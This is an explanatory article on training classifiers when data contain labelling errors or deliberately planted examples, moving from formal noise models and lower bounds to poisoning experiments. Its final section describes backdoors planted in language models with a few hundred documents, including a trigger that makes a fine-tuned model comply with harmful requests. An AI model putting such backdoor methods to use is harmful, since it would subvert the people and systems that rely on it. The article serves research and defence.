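# Machine learning that withstands both labelling errors and deliberate data manipulation

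## Labelling mistakes, planted examples and what a robust learner must do

Robust learning from corrupted data is the study of how to train accurate models when some of the training examples are wrong. Some errors are accidental, as when an annotator misreads an image, a category is ambiguous or a sensor fails. Someone may also insert misleading examples deliberately, to get certain messages past a spam filter or make a recommendation engine favour one product. Researchers use the term label noise for accidental labelling errors and data poisoning for deliberate tampering with the training set. A single dataset can contain both, and a remedy for one may do little against the other.

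### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, an algorithm takes examples that each pair an input with a label and produces a model that labels new inputs. Suppose a hospital wants a model to detect a disease. It has 10,000 scans, each labelled "diseased" or "healthy". Of these, 2,000 actually show the disease and 8,000 do not. The radiologists mislabelled 500 scans, marking 300 diseased scans healthy and 200 healthy scans diseased. An attacker then added 50 scans, bringing the training set to 10,050. The corruption rate, the share of examples that are mislabelled or planted, is 550 in 10,050, or about 5.5 per cent.

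The usual way to train is empirical risk minimisation: among all the models available to it, the algorithm picks one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the standard definition. For m examples, with inputs x₁ to xₘ and labels y₁ to yₘ, the empirical risk of a model h is

(1/m) × (number of examples i for which h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ).

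A model's true risk is its probability of error on a new, honestly labelled case. In a large honest sample, a model's error rate is close to its true risk, so the model with the lowest error rate on the sample has nearly the lowest true risk.

Wrong labels break that link, because the formula then counts disagreements with the recorded labels instead of errors. Even without an attacker, 500 of the hospital's own 10,000 scans are mislabelled. A perfect detector disagrees with those 500 labels and scores 5 per cent, while a model flexible enough to memorise the archive reproduces all 500 mistakes and scores zero. Empirical risk minimisation therefore selects the memorising model. Whether that harms predictions for new patients depends on the pattern of the mistakes, and so on who or what produced them.

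### Telling error from manipulation

Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning by who selects the affected examples and whether the adversary has a budget fixed in advance, not by the size of the damage. Under noise, chance determines whether each clean example can be corrupted as it arrives. Under poisoning, an adversary may choose which examples to alter or insert new ones. The poisoning adversary has a fixed budget, whereas noise has only a rate.

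Both tests distinguish the hospital's misread scans from the planted ones. Nobody chose which 500 scans the radiologists would misread or set 500 as a limit, whereas the attacker designed 50 particular scans and could add no more than that.

Under this scheme, even a hostile adversary counts as a source of noise if it may act only where chance allows. This conflicts with everyday usage and much of the older literature. Theorists worked out most of the formal noise models before attacks on learning systems became a separate field, and they often treated poisoning as an extreme case of noise. Their names for the models are still used. "Nasty noise", which appears below, is an attack by any ordinary standard, and Diochnos classes it as poisoning. He classes "malicious noise" as noise when the adversary's opportunities arise by chance and as poisoning when the adversary has a budget.

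Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* that the classic theory assumes an adversary who wants to raise the learner's overall error rate. The theory does not cover an adversary who wants the model to fail on one particular patient.

### Corruption models, from the mildest to the strongest

The mildest model is random classification noise, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed in 1988. Every label flips with the same probability η, which is below one half. With η at 5 per cent, the hospital would again expect 500 wrong labels. About 400 would be healthy scans marked diseased and 100 the reverse, because healthy scans are four times as common. Most of the radiologists' errors are diseased scans marked healthy, so uniform flipping describes them badly.

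Class-conditional noise fits better because it gives each true class its own error rate. The hospital's rate is 15 per cent for diseased scans (300 in 2,000) and 2.5 per cent for healthy scans (200 in 8,000). Theorists typically require only that the two rates add up to less than one, so one of them may exceed one half. Diochnos considers this useful for pseudo-labels, the labels an earlier model assigns to unlabelled data, because they can be wrong more often than right in some regions.

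Some scans are also harder to read than others. Massart noise allows every input its own flip probability, provided that all of them stay below a common ceiling under one half. Suppose that 500 of the diseased scans show small early lesions, which the radiologists miss 45 per cent of the time, and that they miss 5 per cent of the remaining 1,500. That makes 225 plus 75, the same 300 errors as before, but most of them now fall on early disease. (A looser variant, Tsybakov noise, lets the probability come arbitrarily close to one half as long as such hopeless cases are rare.)

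In malicious classification noise, also called malicious label noise, an adversary chooses some of the labels. Chance still determines which examples the adversary can corrupt, with the same probability η for each, but the adversary may give those examples either label and may base the choice on everything that came before. For example, a scan-reading service might send each scan to a dishonest reader with 5 per cent probability. If about 500 scans reach this reader and 100 of them are diseased, the reader could mark the diseased ones healthy and label the others correctly.

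Fully malicious label noise is closer to Massart noise than its name suggests. Suppose an adversary gets a chance to flip each label with probability η, and takes it more often on some scans than on others. The flip rate then varies from scan to scan but never exceeds η, which is Massart noise. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) credits Sloan and Rivest with an equivalent model in the 1980s, called "malicious misclassification noise". *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) restates the equivalence in terms of an "oblivious" adversary who controls a randomly drawn share of the labels. In the fully malicious version, the adversary can also adapt to earlier examples.

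An adversary who can change the input as well as the label is much more powerful. In Leslie Valiant's 1985 malicious noise model, the adversary can replace the whole example, both scan and label, at each opportunity. The dishonest reader could fill about 500 places with near-copies of one rare tumour, all marked healthy. If the archive holds 40 genuine scans of that tumour, the forgeries outnumber them by about twelve to one, even though the reader didn't choose which scans came up for replacement. Learners can tolerate far less malicious noise than label flipping.

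The strongest adversary in common use inspects the complete dataset before choosing which examples to replace. Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz introduced this model, called nasty noise, in 2002. With forty replacements, 0.4 per cent of the hospital's archive, this adversary could replace every genuine scan of the rare tumour with a mislabelled one. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) let the number of replacements be a random draw that averages η times the sample size, which suggests that the choice of targets matters more to the definition than a fixed number of replacements does.

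Nasty noise is at least as hard to learn under as malicious noise. Whether it is harder depends on the setting, at least for algorithms that run in a practical amount of time. Blanc and colleagues proved that the two are essentially equivalent when the algorithm must cope with any distribution of inputs. When the inputs follow one fixed distribution, and given a standard cryptographic assumption, the tolerable noise rates for some problems differ by an arbitrarily large factor. Part of the reason is that contradictions in the data can reveal tampering. If a forged scan marked healthy duplicates a genuine scan marked diseased, a learner can exploit the contradiction, unless the adversary is able to remove the genuine scan.

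The hospital's attacker is weaker than that, adding 50 examples and deleting none. But the archive as a whole fits none of these models, because it also contains honest mistakes. The nearest match is a hybrid that Scott Decatur described in 1995, in which a label flips at random with one probability, and an adversary replaces the entire example with a smaller probability. Even this model assumes that every label is equally likely to flip, which isn't true of the radiologists' errors. Diochnos knows of no other hybrid that researchers have studied as extensively.

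### What poisoners want, and whether their labels are wrong

Two attackers with the same 50 scans can have different aims. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts the poisoning of training data by aim. Availability poisoning degrades the model's overall performance until the hospital can no longer use it, and ordinary accuracy figures usually reveal the damage. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction on a few chosen cases, perhaps a single patient's scan, and can leave those figures almost unchanged. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to misclassify any input that contains a chosen signal, called the trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of a scan. Subpopulation poisoning falls between general damage and a single victim, and aims at a whole group, such as all patients scanned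 on one make of machine.

*Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning, since the misbehaviour depends on particular inputs. The distinction is still useful in practice because the two attacks require different access. A targeted attacker chooses the victim in advance and has nothing more to do once the training data is poisoned. A backdoor works on any scan that bears the mark, but someone must add the mark when the model is in use, so the attacker needs access both during training and in use.

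The other division concerns the labels. In what *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls dirty-label attacks, the attacker chooses the label for each planted example. In clean-label poisoning, every planted example is correctly labelled, and the harm comes from the input. *SAGE* (2026) defines clean-label attacks more loosely, as ones that perturb the input and leave the original label intact. Diochnos requires the label to be correct for the altered input, so if the alteration turned a healthy scan into a diseased one, the label would have to change too. The stricter definition matters because, under it, a panel of experts could relabel every scan in the archive and find nothing to correct among the planted ones.

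Clean-label attacks need less access than attacks in which the attacker also controls the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared platform and antivirus tools then label it. The hospital would be exposed in the same way if it accepted scans from outside clinics and had its own radiologists label them.

| Aim | Planted scans with wrong labels | Planted scans with correct labels |
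|---|---|---|
| General damage | Obvious tumours marked healthy | Genuine scans with faint added noise that spoils what the model learns from them |
| One patient | Close copies of that patient's diseased scan, marked healthy | Healthy scans, altered so that the model represents them much like the patient's scan |
| Backdoor | Diseased scans with the corner mark, marked healthy | Healthy scans with the corner mark |

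Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the model and its training data intact and alters the input when the model is used. For instance, an attacker might change the pixels of one scan too slightly for a radiologist to notice. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such attackers as having no access to the training data. The effects of poisoning last longer, as *SAGE* notes, because they are in the model itself. Backdoors involve both training and use, but they belong with poisoning because the defect enters during training.

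### What counts as success

A robust learner trains on corrupted data but has to do well on clean cases, so matching the recorded labels is not a goal in itself. The formal goal in Diochnos is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model has an error rate below ε on honest examples, where ε and δ are small numbers the user sets.

For a hospital, the target has to include the error rate among diseased patients and among rare groups of them, because a low average can hide these errors. Suppose a model inherits the radiologists' habit of missing 15 per cent of diseased scans and makes no other mistake. Its error rate on clean cases in the same proportions is only 3 per cent. A model that misses all 40 rare tumours, and nothing else, has an error rate of 0.4 per cent. Diochnos reports recent guarantees for recall, the share of actual positives that a model finds, under random classification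 noise, and regards the stronger noise models as work still to do.

Targeted attacks are harder still to defend against. The learner does not know which case the attacker has in mind, so Balcan and colleagues argue that it must guard against an attack on essentially every possible case. They therefore aim for guarantees for individual predictions, under which a label is correct as long as the attacker corrupted no more than a stated share of the data, even if all of that corruption was aimed at this one case.

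The learner must do this without knowing which examples are corrupt or how. Most theoretical work assumes the learner has an upper bound on the corruption rate, but a real hospital may not have one. A scan with a small lesion marked healthy could be a radiologist's mistake or a planted example. An odd-looking scan with a surprising label could be a forgery or one of very few correct examples of a rare disease. The right responses conflict, because a mistake should be relabelled, a forgery deleted and a rare case given extra weight.

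The hospital also cannot settle the matter by holding back a tenth of its archive as a test set. About 5 per cent of the held-back scans would be wrongly labelled too, so a perfect detector would score about 95 per cent. The test set would probably also include about five of the attacker's scans. If those carried the trigger and the wrong label, the backdoor's output would be counted as correct.

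## Why more data cures random mistakes but not malicious ones

If the hospital cannot tell which 550 of its scans are bad, it could try to outnumber them by collecting more scans. This works for random labelling mistakes, and the theory gives the number of extra scans needed. But collecting more scans can fail completely when someone chooses what to corrupt, even if that person corrupts far fewer scans than the radiologists mislabel.

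### Random flips and the ranking of models

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, made the basic calculation. Suppose that each recorded label flips with probability η and that a model's true error rate is R. The model can disagree with a recorded label in two ways. Either the model is wrong and the label right, with probability R(1 − η), or the model is right and the label wrong, with probability (1 − R)η. (If both are wrong they agree, because there are only two labels.) The sum is the model's noisy error, its rate of disagreement with recorded labels:

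noisy error = R(1 − η) + (1 − R)η = η + (1 − 2η)R.

At 5 per cent noise, a perfect detector has a noisy error of 5 per cent. A model with a true error of 3 per cent has a noisy error of 7.7 per cent, and one with a true error of 10 per cent has a noisy error of 14 per cent. Noise raises every model's error and narrows the gaps between models, but their order stays the same as long as η is below one half. At one half, every model has a noisy error of 50 per cent and the labels carry no information, and above one half the order reverses.

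Diochnos points out that the order holds even when none of the available models is perfect. Blanc and colleagues classify this kind of noise as benign because it affects all examples in the same way.

The memorising model scores zero on the hospital's archive only because it has already fitted those labels. This is consistent with the identity, which gives a model's expected score on fresh labels, where the memoriser would do no better than 5 per cent. Empirical risk minimisation therefore works only if the sample is large enough, relative to the number of available models, for scores on the archive to match scores on fresh labels.

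### What random noise costs in extra scans

When every label is correct, learning from a finite list of N candidate models takes few examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, any model that agrees with all of (1/ε) ln(N/δ) examples has a true error below ε. For a million candidates, a 10 per cent error target and 99 per cent confidence, that is about 184 examples. But a single wrong label can leave no candidate that fits every example, so Angluin and Laird instead chose the candidate with the fewest disagreements.

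The number of scans this needs depends on the gap in noisy error between a perfect model and a bad one, meaning one whose true error is at least ε. By the identity, the perfect model has a noisy error of η and the bad one has at least η + (1 − 2η)ε, so the gap is at least (1 − 2η)ε. If the sample is large enough to estimate every model's noisy error to within half that gap, no bad model can score better than the perfect one.

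Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of m independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. For a single model, the chance of missing by half the gap or more is at most 2 exp(−mε²(1 − 2η)²/2). With |H| models, the chance that any of them misses is at most |H| times as large. Setting this product to δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ 2ε⁻²(1 − 2η)⁻² ln(2|H|/δ).

The noise rate enters only through the factor (1 − 2η)⁻². It is squared because halving a gap quadruples the number of observations needed to detect it. For the same million models, 10 per cent target and 99 per cent confidence:

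| Noise rate η | Cost factor (1 − 2η)⁻² | Scans sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,800 |
| 5 per cent | 1.23 | 4,700 |
| 20 per cent | 2.8 | 10,600 |
| 40 per cent | 25 | 95,600 |

If 5 per cent of its labels were flipped at random, the hospital would need less than a quarter more data than with perfect labels. At 40 per cent it would need 25 times as much, but it could still reach the target.

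The totals are larger than necessary, as the gap between 184 and 3,800 scans at zero noise suggests. Diochnos notes that Laird later found a tighter bound, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Similar results hold for infinite classes of models, with ln|H| replaced by the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. According to *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, about d/(εΔ²) examples suffice at a noise rate of ½ − Δ, ignoring logarithmic factors. Since 1 − 2η equals 2Δ, this bound depends on the noise rate in the same way as before.

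This argument does not apply to a class of models that can memorise the whole archive. Such a class has at least 2ᵐ members, one for every way of labelling m scans, so ln|H| grows at least as fast as m and no sample size satisfies the inequality.

The hospital doesn't know η either, but it only needs an upper bound, which Angluin and Laird showed how to get from the data. If the class contains a perfect model, the lowest disagreement rate in a large sample is close to η. Their procedure tries a bound of 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16 and so on, with a larger sample each time, and stops when some model's disagreement rate falls clearly below the bound. In Diochnos's version, the million-model example needs about 630 scans to test the first bound, and the procedure stops there if some model disagrees with fewer than 12.5 per cent of the labels. At 5 per cent noise, some model almost certainly would,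 and the hospital would then plan for 25 per cent noise, which requires four times as many scans as noise-free labels would.

Even with enough data, finding the best model can require too much computation. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is NP-hard, and so probably intractable in general, even for rules as simple as "diseased if all of these findings are present". Other methods avoid this difficulty for those rules and many other classes. Parity rules, which depend on whether an odd number of certain findings is present, are an exception. They are easy to learn from clean labels, but Diochnos reports a widespread belief that random noise makes them computationally hard to learn, and several cryptographic systems depend on that hardness.

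### An adversary who controls labels at random positions

The sample size that works for random flips also works against an adversary who sets some of the labels, as long as the scans whose labels the adversary controls are chosen at random. Diochnos presents Robert Sloan's proof, in which the labels first flip at random with probability η and the adversary then decides which of the flipped labels to restore. Any set of labels the adversary can produce could have arisen this way.

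Each restored label removes one disagreement between the perfect model and the labels. If a bad model labels that scan correctly, it also loses one disagreement, and the gap between the two models stays the same. If it labels the scan wrongly, it gains a disagreement, and the gap widens by two. Restoring labels therefore never narrows the gap, so by this measure the adversary does the most damage by flipping every label it can, which is ordinary random noise. Diochnos remarks that "malicious" is a slightly paradoxical name for noise that generally produces fewer wrong labels than random noise does.

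The theorem also applies to the radiologists, who mislabel 15 per cent of diseased scans and 2.5 per cent of healthy ones. An adversary could produce the same errors if it had a 15 per cent chance to change each scan's label and left most of the healthy ones unchanged. At 15 per cent, a sample about 2.04 times the noise-free size is enough.

However, the argument requires the class to contain a perfect model, and it guarantees only that this model ranks above the bad ones, not that the rest of the ranking is preserved. With the radiologists' error rates, each percentage point of missed disease adds 0.7 points to a model's noisy error, while each point of false alarms adds 0.95. Suppose the hospital has two models. One misses disease in 1 per cent of all scans and makes no other errors, so its noisy error is 5.7 per cent. The other raises false alarms on 0.8 per cent of all scans and makes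 no other errors, so its noisy error is 5.76 per cent. Empirical risk minimisation picks the first model, which is less accurate and misses disease, and more scans labelled in the same way would make that choice more certain.

### An adversary who chooses the scans

Diochnos ends with an example in which the adversary does choose the positions. His models count how many yes-or-no features are present and assign one label to each possible count. In a simplified version, suppose the hospital's 10,000 scans fall into 100 groups of 100, one for each count. The best-fitting model gives each group its more common label.

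If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, each group contains about five wrong labels and the majority is almost always right. An attacker who can choose which labels to change would leave 90 groups alone and flip 51 labels in each of the other ten. That takes 510 flips, about as many mistakes as the radiologists make, but the model is then wrong about all ten groups and has a true error of 10 per cent. More generally, Diochnos shows that an attacker who can alter slightly more than a share ε/2 of the labels can force a true error of at least ε. His proof requires a large sample, so that every group the attacker wants to overturn contains some scans.

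More data helps against an attacker only if the attacker's share of the labels shrinks. With a million scans in the same 100 groups, an attacker who still controlled 5.1 per cent of the labels could overturn ten groups, as before. An attacker limited to 510 flips could not overturn any, because each group would now hold 10,000 scans. A hospital that expands its archive by accepting scans from more outside clinics could face either kind of attacker.

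### A limit that no sample size removes

The adversary in Valiant's malicious noise model can't choose which examples to corrupt, but it can replace both the scan and its label, which is enough to concentrate the damage. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learner can guarantee a true error below ε once the malicious noise rate reaches ε/(1 + ε), however many examples it receives. Their proof draws positive and negative examples from separate sources. The following version, from Diochnos, uses a single source.

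Suppose that only two images, u and v, ever occur. Image u makes up a share 1 − ε of honest cases and v makes up the remaining ε. Two candidate models agree that u is diseased but disagree about v, and one of them is correct. At every opportunity, the adversary submits v with the wrong label. The learner then receives three kinds of example:

| Example | Probability |
|---|---|
| u with the correct label | (1 − η)(1 − ε) |
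| v with the correct label | (1 − η)ε |
| v with the wrong label | η |

The correct and wrong labels for v are equally common when (1 − η)ε = η, which means η = ε/(1 + ε). At that rate, the data have the same distribution whichever candidate is correct. A learner that labels v "diseased" is right if one candidate is true and wrong if the other is. A wrong label for v alone gives an error of ε, so in one of the two cases the learner misses the target at least half the time. A larger sample only gives stronger evidence that the labels for v split evenly. If the noise rate is higher, the adversary can leave the surplus examples unchanged and use the same attack.

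For an error target of 1 per cent, the limit is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99 per cent, which allows about 99 forgeries among 10,000 examples. Of the 9,901 honest examples, 1 per cent are copies of v, so v has about 99 correct labels and 99 wrong ones. With a million examples, the two counts are still equal, at about 9,900 each. By contrast, random label flips at a rate of 40 per cent only increase the number of examples needed to reach the same target.

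The hospital's 50 planted scans make up 0.4975 per cent of its 10,050. Setting ε/(1 + ε) to that figure gives a floor of 0.5 per cent. If some kind of scan accounts for 50 of the 10,000 genuine ones, 50 forgeries with the opposite label cancel them out. (The theorem assumes random replacements at a fixed rate instead of 50 additions, so the floor is approximate.)

The theorem applies to any class containing two models that agree on one input and disagree on another, which includes almost every useful class, but it is a worst-case result and establishes only that some distribution of inputs defeats the learner. The hospital's scans may not follow such a distribution. If the disputed kind of scan made up 3 per cent of the archive, there would be 300 genuine examples against the 50 forgeries, and the correct label would keep its majority. Kearns and Li chose the worst case deliberately, because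 they wanted algorithms that work for any distribution of inputs and saw little sense in combining that demand with an assumption that errors are well behaved.

Below the limit, more data helps, but the number of examples needed rises steeply as the noise rate approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that, near the limit, minimising disagreements needs at least on the order of dε/Δ² examples, where Δ is now the distance between the noise rate and the limit. For a 1 per cent error target, raising the malicious noise rate from 0.9 to 0.98 per cent multiplies this lower bound by about 80.

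### Planted examples with correct labels

Having experts check every label may not protect a hospital, because an attacker could also do damage without the wrong labels discussed so far. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who can add any number of correctly labelled examples. The attacker knows the training set and the case they want the model to get wrong. The measure of success is the attackable rate, the probability that such an attacker could cause an error on a new case. It can never be lower than the ordinary error rate, because the attacker can choose to add nothing.

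The attackable rate, meaning the share of patients an attacker can cause to be misdiagnosed by adding correctly labelled scans, can be far higher than the error rate. Suppose a model uses a single measurement between 0 and 1 and must mark one interval of values, possibly empty, as diseased. No value actually indicates disease, so every training scan is healthy. One learner marks the widest interval that contains no healthy scan. With many training scans spread along the line, its error rate is small, and adding correctly labelled scans can't raise it much. But an attacker who wants a particular healthy patient diagnosed with the disease can add healthy scans everywhere except around that patient's value, until the gap there is the widest left. This works against every patient whose exact value is missing from the training set, so the attackable rate is 100 per cent.

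Another learner marks the smallest interval that contains all the diseased scans, or nothing if there are none. Adding correctly labelled scans can only extend that interval towards the true one, so it never creates a new error. Both learners fit the training data perfectly and differ only in which perfect fit they select. Blum and colleagues found similarly safe learners for several other classes, including unions of a fixed number of intervals.

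For linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold, no safe learner exists in general. With three inputs, the boundary is a plane, and the proof places all the data on a sphere. The true boundary cuts the sphere in a circle, and all the honest training scans lie on that circle and are correctly labelled "diseased". To attack a new case on the circle, the attacker draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at that case, then adds points from the second circle, which the true classifier labels "healthy".

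The learner now has two circles, one diseased and one healthy, which meet at the case it must classify. The data would look the same if the second circle were the true boundary and the attacker had added the first. The new case is diseased under one explanation and healthy under the other, so any algorithm gets it wrong half the time. The attacker can do this to every case not already in the training set. As in Kearns and Li's proof, two different truths produce the same data, but here every label is correct.

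The construction needs data exactly on the boundary. Robust learning becomes possible if there is a margin, an empty strip on either side of the boundary. Blum and colleagues describe a learner that covers the space with balls small enough that all honest scans in a ball share a label, then gives each new scan the label of a training scan in the same ball. If the data are scaled to fit in a ball of radius one and no honest data lie within 1/16 of the boundary, the guarantee allows for up to 256 small balls with two input features and over a trillion with ten. The learner needs training data in nearly all the balls where patients' scans are likely to fall.

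Blum and colleagues proved that, for the same margin and more than 256 inputs, every algorithm needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a 1 per cent attackable rate, their formula implies that 1,200 scans are too few with 1,000 inputs, as are 3.1 million with 2,000 inputs and 7.7 billion with 3,000. These are again worst cases, and the attacker in the proof adds as many points as the honest training set contains.

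Some standard methods fail against a much smaller attack. A support vector machine picks the linear boundary with the widest gap between the two classes, and it makes optimal use of its data when there is no attack. But in high dimensions, a new diseased scan can be far from every diseased scan in the training set. An attacker can then add one correctly labelled healthy scan that is closer to the new scan than any of the diseased training scans are, and the boundary moves to put the new scan on the healthy side. With 2,000 inputs, even 790,000 training scans would not keep the attackable rate down to 1 per cent in the worst case against one planted scan.

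More data does help when the number of planted examples has a fixed limit, t, and the learner is designed around that limit. Blum and colleagues split the training set at random into 10t + 1 blocks, train a model on each and take a majority vote. Since t planted examples can affect at most t blocks, they can change the vote only on cases that many of the untouched models already get wrong. With the hospital's 50 planted scans, the method needs 501 blocks, which leaves only about 20 scans to train each model. The total sample needed grows roughly in proportion to t, and for some hypothesis classes no algorithm can do substantially better.

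An attacker who can replace existing examples can succeed with a smaller share of the data as the dataset grows. Blum and colleagues cite earlier results by Saeed Mahloujifar, Mohammad Mahmoody and others on an attacker who swaps training examples for other correctly labelled ones. If the learner already has a non-negligible chance of getting a particular case wrong, replacing about √m of the m training examples can make that error almost certain, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is on the order of 100 scans in an archive of 10,000, or 1 per cent, and 1,000 scans in an archive of a million, or 0.1 per cent.

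The voting method gives the same guarantee if the planted examples are mislabelled, and the lower bound on the sample size it needs holds even if they are all labelled correctly. Blum and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case over classes of a given VC dimension, an attack that plants a limited number of examples is not fundamentally easier to resist when those examples have correct labels.

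## How poisoning works and how many planted examples it takes

The attackers in these proofs know the training set, the learning algorithm and often the case they want the model to get wrong. Real attackers rarely know that much, but experiments suggest that they may not need to, and that a few hundred planted documents can put a backdoor into a language model trained on billions of words.

### Why a few consistent examples are enough

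Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program takes a small batch of examples, calculates how a slight change in each of the model's weights would change the error on that batch, and moves each weight a short step in the direction that reduces the error. It then repeats this with the next batch. An example moves only the weights that affect its own prediction, and the change lasts only if other examples don't push those weights back.

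Suppose the hospital's attacker plants 50 diseased scans that carry a small mark in the corner and the label "healthy". A much simplified detector gives each scan a score s and converts it into a probability of disease, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). One weight, v, responds only to the mark:

s = (score from the rest of the scan) + v × t,

where t is 1 if the mark is present and 0 if it is not. For a scan with recorded label y (1 for diseased, 0 for healthy), gradient descent changes v by

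α(y − p)t,

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the steps. An unmarked scan has t = 0, so it leaves v alone. The 10,000 genuine scans never touch this weight, and neither would a million more. Every planted scan lowers it.

Suppose the rest of each planted scan earns a score of 4, which means a 98 per cent probability of disease, α is 0.1 and the other weights stay fixed. The first planted scan lowers v by 0.098, and later ones lower it by a little less as the prediction moves towards "healthy". After about 50 planted scans, v reaches −4 and the mark cancels the evidence of disease. A more confident detector or a smaller learning rate would require more planted scans, but the calculation doesn't depend on the number of genuine scans.

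The radiologists' 500 mistakes have no such weight that they alone affect. Most of the mislabelled scans resemble correctly labelled ones, which push the same weights the other way. In a real network, no weight responds only to the mark either, so training on genuine scans can slowly undo what the network learned from the planted ones. This effect is weak as long as genuine scans rarely resemble marked ones.

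### From support vector machines to web text

An attacker's options depend partly on which part of the data they control. An attacker who can only flip labels can shift the boundary between classes, while one who can only change inputs is limited to clean-label poisoning. An attacker who can write whole training examples can pair any input with any output, and so can train the model to behave in a chosen way when a trigger appears.

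A single well-placed example can move the boundary of a support vector machine. These models were early targets of poisoning, and Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov published *Poisoning attacks against support vector machines* in 2012.

Language models made poisoning much easier, because developers gather most of the training text from the public web. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical* that an outsider could buy expired web addresses that published datasets still point to, or edit Wikipedia shortly before someone copies it. They estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text.

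Researchers did not know how much text an attacker would need. In experiments on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, they had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), that is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If an attack required a fixed percentage, larger models would be safer because they train on more text, and the attacker would need to plant more documents.

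### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule for using a computing budget efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They tested each of these eight combinations of model and dataset with 100, 250 and 500 planted documents, and trained each of the resulting 24 configurations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

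The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, and the team placed these documents at random in the training data. They chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can be measured only after the model has been trained to refuse them.

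To measure success, they had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model would be choosing among at each step, so it is low for fluent text and very high for random text. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 or 500 planted documents, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training, but it did not work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the standard dataset for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent of the dataset for the 13-billion-parameter model.

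Larger models are trained on more clean text, which might dilute the attack, but they learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. The runs on half and double the usual data help separate these effects, because they vary the amount of clean text fourfold while keeping model size fixed. The attack worked about equally well across these runs.

The experiments give rough evidence that models of all sizes need the same number of planted documents. With only three doses tested, the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250. The successes and failures would have been the same if the requirement had risen from 110 documents for the smallest model to 240 for the largest. The training curves give more precise evidence, especially in the runs with 500 planted documents, where models of all sizes acquired the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of them. Any growth in the requirement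 over this range must be far slower than the twentyfold growth in the data.

### What changes the number

Souly and colleagues also ran experiments that needed less compute, in which they continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original pretraining. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of planted examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack's success again depended on how many the model had seen.

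They also started from three points in Pythia's pretraining, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text, with the same learning rate each time. In all three cases the backdoor worked well after four batches made up entirely of planted text. Four batches hold about 4,100 sequences, many more than 250. The two figures are not directly comparable because the behaviours differ, but the number of planted examples per batch also seems to matter. When the team put more planted examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on planted text, and that a batch with many planted examples uses them all in a single step. They have not tested this directly.

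The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage of training on a smaller set of requests and good answers. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on planted examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. For every planted example, they included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of planted examples needed. According to a formula they fitted to these runs, the attack needs about 30 planted examples to succeed 80 per cent of the time in the smaller dataset and 34 in the larger, although they caution that other formulas would fit about as well.

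They repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 planted examples. Fifty examples are 5 per cent of the smallest dataset and 0.05 per cent of the largest.

The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. When the team lowered it by a factor of 16, the number of planted examples needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90. The simplified detector behaves the same way, because with a smaller α each planted scan moves v less. The number of planted examples that is dangerous therefore depends on the training procedure and the behaviour, and only weakly on the amount of clean data.

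### How long a backdoor lasts

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal such a backdoor. On seven standard benchmarks, a poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean model. Further training on clean text weakens the backdoor. In one Pythia run, its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so the decline slowed over time. Backdoors that all worked almost perfectly at first weakened at different speeds, depending on how researchers had spread the planted text across batches. Three comparisons were too few to show why.

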